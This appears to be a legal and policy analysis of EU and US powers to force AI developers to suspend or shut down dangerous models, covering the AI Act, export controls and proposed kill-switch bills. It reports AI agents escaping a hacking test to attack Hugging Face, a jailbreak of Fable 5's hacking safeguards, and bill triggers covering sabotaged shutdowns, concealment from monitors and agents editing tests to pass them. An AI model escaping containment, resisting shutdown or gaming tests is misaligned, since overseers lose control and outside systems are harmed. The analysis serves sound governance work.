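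Free open-source software is exempt if nobody developed or supplied it commercially. But if a start-up substantially modifies a model by removing its safeguards and sells the modified version, the start-up counts as that version's manufacturer. This is fairer than the Future of Life Institute's bill, which would usually charge only the original developer.

Even a successful claim would leave out many of the losses.

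| Loss from the attack | Recoverable under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Medical costs and lost earnings of the injured | Yes |
| Pain, suffering and grief | As far as German law allows |
| Damage to homes and private cars | Yes |
| Damage to a car used for both work and family | Yes |
| Damage to the chemical plant | No |
| Lost income of businesses that had to close | No |
| The state's spending on evacuation and clean-up | No |

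Public health insurers that had paid for patients' treatment could take over the patients' claims for that cost. The chemical company would have to sue under German negligence law and prove that the developer was at fault. Businesses that had lost only income would usually get nothing under that law either.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a second directive in September 2022 to help with fault-based claims. It would have covered companies and public bodies as well as individuals, and any kind of loss that national law compensates.

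Its main provision would have made causation easier to prove. Suppose the chemical company could prove that the developer had skipped a legally required safety test and that the model had attacked the plant. If the test was reasonably likely to have prevented the attack, a court could have presumed that it would have, and the developer would have had to prove otherwise.

The proposal would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about "high-risk" AI systems, and presume a breach of duty if they refused. The AI Act defines high-risk systems mostly by their use, for example in hiring or critical infrastructure, so a general-purpose model would not automatically have qualified. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption of causation would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. Claimants would still have had to prove fault.

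In February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between governments and Parliament. Industry groups had argued that the Product Liability Directive and the AI Act made the proposal unnecessary. This argument is reasonable for injured individuals, who have gained similar presumptions under the Product Liability Directive, but not for businesses and states, which cannot use that directive.

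Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West" that would benefit large technology companies. Consumer and digital-rights groups also asked for new liability rules. The announcement came in the same week that US Vice President JD Vance attacked European technology regulation in a speech in Paris, but the Commission denied giving in to American pressure.

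### What the Commission can order

Under the AI Act, the Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Four articles set out its main powers:

- *Article 91* lets it demand documents and other information from a developer, by a deadline it sets.
- *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm.
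- *Article 93* lets it request that a developer comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern".
- *Article 101* lets it fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer must have broken the Act, or failed to comply with one of these requests, intentionally or negligently.

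Systemic risks include loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. When the Commission evaluates a model, its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand the model's weights and the same access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing.

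Under the text of Article 93, the AI Office can restrict models from the European market, although Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that it cannot. Scannell is right that fines are the Office's ultimate sanction. A developer with €40 billion in turnover would risk a fine of €1.2 billion for ignoring a recall. Scannell also points out that a restriction may achieve little if people can still find the model on the internet.

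### How quickly it could act

Before it can fine a developer, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can also see the evidence against it, although some confidential documents are open only to its outside lawyers and experts. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The 2026 regulation also gives the Commission an emergency power, in force since 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before opening a case, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. This requires an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding (one made on first examination) that the developer broke the Act. The provision sets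 no minimum wait, so the Commission could in principle act within days or even hours. It also sets no expiry date for the order.

This trigger is narrower than the one Califano used against phenformin, because it requires a likely breach as well as a danger. In practice the difference may be small, because a developer whose model poses an urgent danger has probably failed to reduce its risks adequately.

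Article 94 gives developers procedural rights from an older EU law on product checks. They normally have at least 10 working days to comment on a measure before it takes effect. In an emergency the authority can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. A developer could also ask the EU's courts to annul the measure. It would stay in force meanwhile unless a judge suspended it, which normally requires proof of serious and irreparable harm.

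A developer would have a serious argument for annulment. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures. The Commission added them in a regulation that was supposed to set out only detailed procedures, and EU law does not let it give itself important new powers through such a regulation. Disobeying an interim measure is also not a listed ground for a fine under Article 101, so the Commission might have to base a fine on the original breach or make a separate request under Article 93. Parliament and the member states could remove both doubts by writing the emergency power into the Act.

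### The planned investigations and the research exemption

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' intrusions by the end of July 2026, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In August it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

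OpenAI and Anthropic also handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, has said that the first requests to leading developers covered, among other things, whether their models run in environments that the models cannot break out of.

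On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Almost five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face. This is slow, but it is weak evidence of how fast the Commission would move in an emergency, because the attack had ended before anyone traced it to OpenAI.

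The companies' best defence is the AI Act's exemption for research. The Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service, according to ETO AGORA's copy of the text. OpenAI was testing the model that led the attack on Hugging Face and had not released it.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory. The agents did attack real systems, but OpenAI meant its test to stay inside a laboratory. The Commission told MLex that it would judge each incident separately, and that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. That argument fits a model that employees use for everyday work better than one still being tested. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure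 to assess risks during internal research.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks case-by-case decisions leave too much uncertainty. He wants the Act updated if the exemption turns out to cover models that escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" once an agent starts operating in the real world. This is a good reason to narrow the exemption, but its current wording favours the companies when the model was unreleased.

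On that reading, a catastrophe during testing could fall outside both EU laws, because the Product Liability Directive also excludes products that never reached the market. Victims would then have to prove fault under national law, without the help the withdrawn directive would have given them.

The Commission may struggle to fine OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack even if the exemption does not apply. The attack ended on 13 July, and the power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August. OpenAI could argue that a fine would be retroactive. MLex reported a later incident, in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website. If that incident happened after 2 August, this argument would not apply to it.

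## The June 2026 order against Anthropic: export controls used as an emergency power

The United States has no statute that lets officials suspend a dangerous AI model in the way that the health secretary can suspend a drug. When the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it used export controls, which exist to keep American technology away from hostile foreign powers. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide within hours, and they stayed off for 18 days.

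### The bypass and the order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block hacking tasks, which were the only barrier between ordinary users and the abilities of Mythos 5.

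On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

The two sides describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. People close to Anthropic say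 that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and offered no details of the threat. They deny that the company refused to fix anything. In both accounts, the government first asked for a voluntary withdrawal and did not get one.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. In a letter to Amodei, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The licence requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

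Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The public had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

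Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

The government published no tests of its own. Officials said that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, and that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials were also worried because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never mentioned this in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

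On the public evidence, Anthropic was right about this particular bypass, because attackers could get elsewhere anything they lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn. The government's broader concern was more reasonable. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, and a bypass within days of release gave officials some reason to worry about what might come next. Chinese access to Mythos would also have justified urgent action on that model, though less clearly on Fable 5.

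Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Amazon's warning and the quick settlement suggest a real security concern. Because Lutnick gave so few reasons, outsiders cannot rule out a mixture of motives.

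### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and left Fable 5 under the original order.

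Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, at the cost of refusing more harmless coding requests. It had also made three commitments to the government:

- to look for security risks and address them
- to work with officials on protocols for these models and future ones
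- to report malicious activity.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The law firm points out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

### The legal basis

The Export Administration Regulations require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

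BIS can publish a new restriction for everyone, or it can send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice, effective immediately, that the company needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but the letter to Anthropic covered nearly every foreigner in the world.

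One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave this finding some factual basis, but describes its use for a worldwide requirement as "without precedent". The government could argue that a worldwide requirement is needed because a Chinese spy can open an account from any country, but the order did not restrict Americans' accounts, which a spy could also use.

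Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and allows BIS to impose them by letter. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Act also sets out a process for identifying such technologies that involves several agencies and public comment. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process.

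Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). That answer is sound under section 744.22(b), which BIS can use alone, but weak under section 4817, where the power to impose interim controls depends on the process for identifying the technology.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

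Customers send questions to Fable 5 over the internet and get answers back, but the model's weights never leave Anthropic's servers. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, and Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter.

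The government could argue that remote use can amount to taking the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of the answers it receives. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the possibility of distillation should not turn ordinary use into an export. It draws an analogy to the rule for software, under which giving a foreigner in the United States a program's human-readable source code is a deemed export but giving them the machine-readable version is not, even though an expert can sometimes recover the source code from it.

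Rozenshtein describes a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. The customer clearly receives the answer, so the dispute about remote use would matter less. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, which makes sense only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, such as help with a recipe.

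| Who gets access | Do existing export rules apply? |
|---|---|
| A foreign data centre that receives the weights | Probably |
| A foreign employee in the United States who handles the weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A foreign customer who uses the model remotely | Doubtful |
| An American customer in the United States | No |
| Anyone who downloads published weights | Generally not |

A court could have settled the question in the third row. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the export statute, among other laws. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that the company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on the question.

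Legion also could not have relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from it. A plaintiff must instead show that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly acted outside its powers, and courts rarely accept the second argument.

### Other powers the President could use

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so the law suits remote use of AI models better than export controls do. But IEEPA's Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that exemption to stop the government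 from removing TikTok from American app stores.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President demand information from companies and require them to fill some orders before others. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their safety tests. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that a president could in theory give chips only to developers that met safety conditions, or order other developers to prioritize different work. The memo describes this as unlikely because no president had used the power to allocate resources since the Cold War. Congress must also keep renewing the Act, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025.

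None of these laws clearly lets a president stop an American developer from serving American customers. If a catastrophe began with a domestic user, or with a model running inside the developer's offices, officials would have to interpret a statute even more broadly than Lutnick did.

### Constitutional and statutory limits

An emergency does not by itself give the President new powers. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. Truman did not rely on any statute, and Congress had earlier declined to let presidents seize plants in labour disputes.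 Lutnick was in a stronger position because he cited a statute and Congress had not refused him power over remote use.

In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court read an emergency statute narrowly, holding by six votes to three that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize any executive power of vast economic or political importance.

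Restricting exports is much closer to the plain purpose of an export law than raising tariffs is to the purpose of IEEPA. A brief order against two models may not raise a major question, but a permanent rule requiring every developer to get permission before releasing a model probably would. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law to create such a rule.

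Due process allows officials to act first in an emergency if a hearing follows quickly. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, because the owner could get a prompt review. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell its wind farms near a naval site. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received only verbal evidence, so it could have made an argument similar to the one in *Ralls*. The government would have replied that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners.

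The First Amendment could also limit such orders. In *Bernstein v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge held that the government could not require a mathematician to get an export licence before publishing encryption code, because the code was speech. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people use it to write, but not its weights. Even if the Constitution protects a model, a licensing scheme could survive with the right safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt review by a judge, and that the censor bear the burden of proof, none of which the June order provided.

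### What speed gained and what was missing

The shutdown came about a day after Amazon's call, while the FAA took three days to ground the 737 MAX after its second crash. If the bypass had given criminals abilities that no other model offered, a day's delay could have mattered a great deal.

Suppose the shutdown cost Anthropic and its customers $100 million a day, or $1.8 billion in all. By the logic of the Hand formula, it was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than 0.18 percentage points. If Anthropic's tests were right, the shutdown barely reduced that chance, since attackers could use other models. Officials could not have been sure of that on the first afternoon, but they could have repeated the tests within days.

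Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that checked passports could have kept serving every American customer, including criminals. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, who were among the people best placed to fix the problem, from using the models for two weeks.

Lutnick never defined how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify an order. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every developer would halt all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. Together with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it has since proposed a scale that would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. In June, how much the jailbreak added to existing tools would have mattered most. However,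 developers have an interest in a lenient scale, so a regulator would need to check their scores.

Kessler told Congress that the order reflected the government's "evaluation of the risks" and pointed to Commerce's AI testing centre. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Unless Commerce publishes its evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers changed their assessment or officials acted without the centre's support. By contrast, when Califano suspended phenformin, he gave his reasons and a court reviewed them.

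The order also had no end date. An order that lapsed after a week unless officials justified it to a judge would have taken effect just as quickly and been much harder to abuse. Bills now before Congress would create a dedicated shutdown power.

### Did it become licensing?

Ten days before the export-control order, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The process was voluntary, and the executive order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

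OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI made the model generally available after the administration gave it what Axios called "the green light" on 8 July, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Later that month, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new frontier models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

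A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases. But Lutnick had said his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process.

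For the most capable models, this amounted to licensing that summer, because developers waited for permission and had reason to fear going ahead without it. But it lacked the features that make a licensing system tolerable. The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers. Developers who have not seen the framework cannot prepare for it, and the public cannot check whether officials apply it equally to friends and critics.

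The weak legal basis may not matter much. A developer that defied the next letter might win in court, but its executives would risk prosecution in the meantime. If it complied and sued instead, it would lose sales while it waited for a ruling, and the government could avoid that ruling by withdrawing the order before the judge decided.

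## Proposed shutdown powers in the United States and Britain

In June 2026 the Trump administration used an export law against two of Anthropic's models, because no American statute gave it a direct way to stop them. Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed laws that would let officials order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system. The proposals differ on whether officials can act before something goes wrong, and whether a judge should rule before or after the shutdown.

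### The case for a dedicated power

The main argument for shutdown powers is that the government could use them quickly. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face over three days in July, far less time than an agency needs to write a rule. A court can issue an urgent order within hours, but the government must first show that the developer is probably breaking a law, and American law does not generally forbid running a dangerous model.

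An order is also useless if the company cannot carry it out. The office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2026) points out in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* that nothing currently requires developers to keep a working way to intervene. A developer can easily turn off a chatbot on its own servers, but stopping thousands of agents that have started programs on other people's computers is harder, as is cutting off one group of attackers without cutting off a hospital. Developers have to build those abilities before an emergency.

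The best argument for a shutdown statute is that officials will probably stop a model that frightens them whether or not Congress has passed a law for it. Commerce Secretary Lutnick did this in June without defining the danger, holding a hearing or setting an end date. A statute could give officials a clearer power and limit how they use it.

Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut these systems down. This is limited evidence that voters support the bill, because they may want companies to be able to shut their systems down without wanting the government to control that ability.

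### The case against

Officials may shut down a model by mistake, which would do more harm the more people rely on it. A shutdown could also help attackers. If officials turned off Mythos 5 during a cyberattack, the organisations that use it for defence would lose it while the attackers switched to another model.

A shutdown power also gives politicians leverage over companies, even if they never use it. A developer that fears an order may agree to demands unrelated to safety. Some observers suspected that the June order was retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

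Spies could target the switch, and any who took control of it could cut off every bank and power company that depended on the model.

Most of these are reasons to limit the power and protect the switch, not to abandon them. But no drafting can solve the problem of copied weights or models that run abroad, because an order affects only the systems its recipient controls.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

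Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill, H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

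The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through an interface or hosted service, and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These definitions leave out a new developer with a dangerous model and few customers, and probably a developer that only publishes weights for others to download. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update them every year and could close these gaps.

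Companies would need the ability to stop a model from running, to cut off all its users or a single account, and to shut it down completely. They would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
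- a model's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which means that a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of the four triggers requires any harm. Loss of control is especially broad. If a programmer tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent edits the tests instead, it has pursued an unintended goal. Under a literal reading, the company must report the incident, and the Secretary may issue an order. Because millions of people use these agents, the Secretary would nearly always have grounds for an order against any large developer.

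The real limit is that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Edited tests would hardly justify a shutdown, while an attack on a power grid might. The bill also lists milder steps for officials to consider when they write the rules, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its users to an earlier version. An emergency order would work like this:

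1. The Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred, and issues the order. The company gets no hearing first.
2. The company carries out the order, saves the model's weights and records, and warns users where practicable.
3. Within 48 hours, the company may ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime.
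4. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
5. Within 60 days of the order, the company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it.

The company might therefore have to wait a week for an answer from the same official who issued the order. It could probably go to court sooner, and the Kill Switch Act does not stop judges from suspending an order while they review it. The bill sets no standard of proof and no expiry date. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so.

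The maximum penalty is $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order and $2 million a day for other violations. A company that takes in more than $7.3 billion a year from a model, or $20 million a day, might find the fine cheaper than a shutdown. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order. Defying the court can lead to jail for contempt, which would probably be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

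### Testing the bill on the two incidents its sponsors cite

Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face intrusion and the June order against Anthropic, though the bill might not have applied to either.

An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they attacked Hugging Face. The government could argue that breaking out put them outside the test, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the whole run was a structured test. The research exemption in the EU's AI Act raises nearly the same dispute.

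OpenAI could also argue that the bill does not cover unreleased models. The company would meet the bill's definition because it sells access to other expensive models, but that definition is based on technology that a company makes available to third parties. The sponsors blame GPT-5.6 Sol for the attack, but a different model, which OpenAI had never released, led it.

Even if the government won both arguments, the order would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended. OpenAI had discovered on 5 July that the agents had taken over an internal system, and this might have counted as an earlier incident. But the 15-day deadline for reporting it would also have fallen on 20 July.

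The June case fits even less well. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing Fable 5, and nobody had reported any harm from it. Homeland Security might argue that a jailbroken model pursues the attacker's goal instead of the developer's. But the exclusion probably covers discoveries made by testers, so officials would have had to wait for a real attack.

The trigger is therefore too easy to meet for minor misbehaviour and too hard to meet for a model that testers have shown to be dangerous. Wording already in the bill could fix part of this. When writing rules on what companies must be able to do, the Secretary must consider measures for cases with "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. Congress could apply the same standard to emergency orders and end the testing exclusion as soon as a model reaches systems outside the test.

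### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on the same day. It grew out of their 269-page draft from June, and its emergency power is much more carefully written.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even before any incident occurs. There must be a present or impending risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The risk must come from a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

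The power covers development and internal use as well as release, and it does not exclude testing. It could therefore have applied to OpenAI's agents in July if Commerce had found that they might do $1 billion of damage. Commerce would also have been more likely to learn of them in time, because developers would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours. A report on the takeover of 5 July would have been due by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

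An order would start as provisional, requiring only a preliminary determination by the Secretary. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. It then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show "adequate evidence", the standard the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses for emergency orders against reactors.

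A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep its requirements in force, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must rescind any order once the danger has passed.

These limits are better than anything in the Kill Switch Act, but the bill also bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except to decide whether the law itself is constitutional. An official could turn a model off for 45 days and then let the order lapse, and no judge would ever rule on the evidence. The 18-day June shutdown would have fitted within that period. At the $100 million a day assumed for that shutdown, a mistaken order could cost $4.5 billion before a court could review it.

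A federal trial court in Washington may hear a challenge to an order once it is final. The court must set a schedule within 10 days. It can overturn the order only if the order is unlawful or unreasonable, a standard that favours the government.

Commerce would have struggled to justify the June order under this bill. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and Anthropic showed that other public models could find the same software flaws. In response, Commerce could cite another clause, which exempts information only if people can get it in similar form from a source other than an AI model.

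The bill would also make this power the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit is meant to prevent improvised orders like the one in June, but an official could avoid it by giving a different reason. In his letter, Lutnick relied partly on the danger that foreign military-intelligence agencies would use the models, and a future secretary could claim that this was the only reason.

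The definition of a frontier model is a more serious weakness. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁶ training operations. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer operations to train, so the emergency power would probably not cover them, however dangerous they were. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so the law would cover fewer models of a given capability as developers learn to train them with less computing.

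A company that disobeys an order could have to pay up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years. This offence is much easier to justify than a crime of causing a catastrophe, because an executive who has received an order knows exactly what it forbids. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further with a bill that would ban superintelligence and punish developers who defy the ban with up to 20 years in prison.

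Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed private verifier. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Verifiers would get a liability shield that uses the PREP Act's definition of wilful misconduct. If a verifier carelessly passed a model that later killed thousands of people, the victims' families could not sue the verifier. They could still sue the developer, because the bill leaves generally applicable state law in place.

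A new Under Secretary for AI Security would run most of this system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing so little to set up that office. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and must consult that person about emergency orders, but can ignore the advice. The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding, but only if the department has published methods for one. That gives a secretary who wants more discretion a reason not to publish the methods.

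### Anthropic's draft: a judge decides first

On 16 October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its thresholds nearly match those in the FRONTIER Act, but the Commerce Department could not stop a model on its own. It would have to convince a federal judge in Washington that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the judge would decide whether to stop it.

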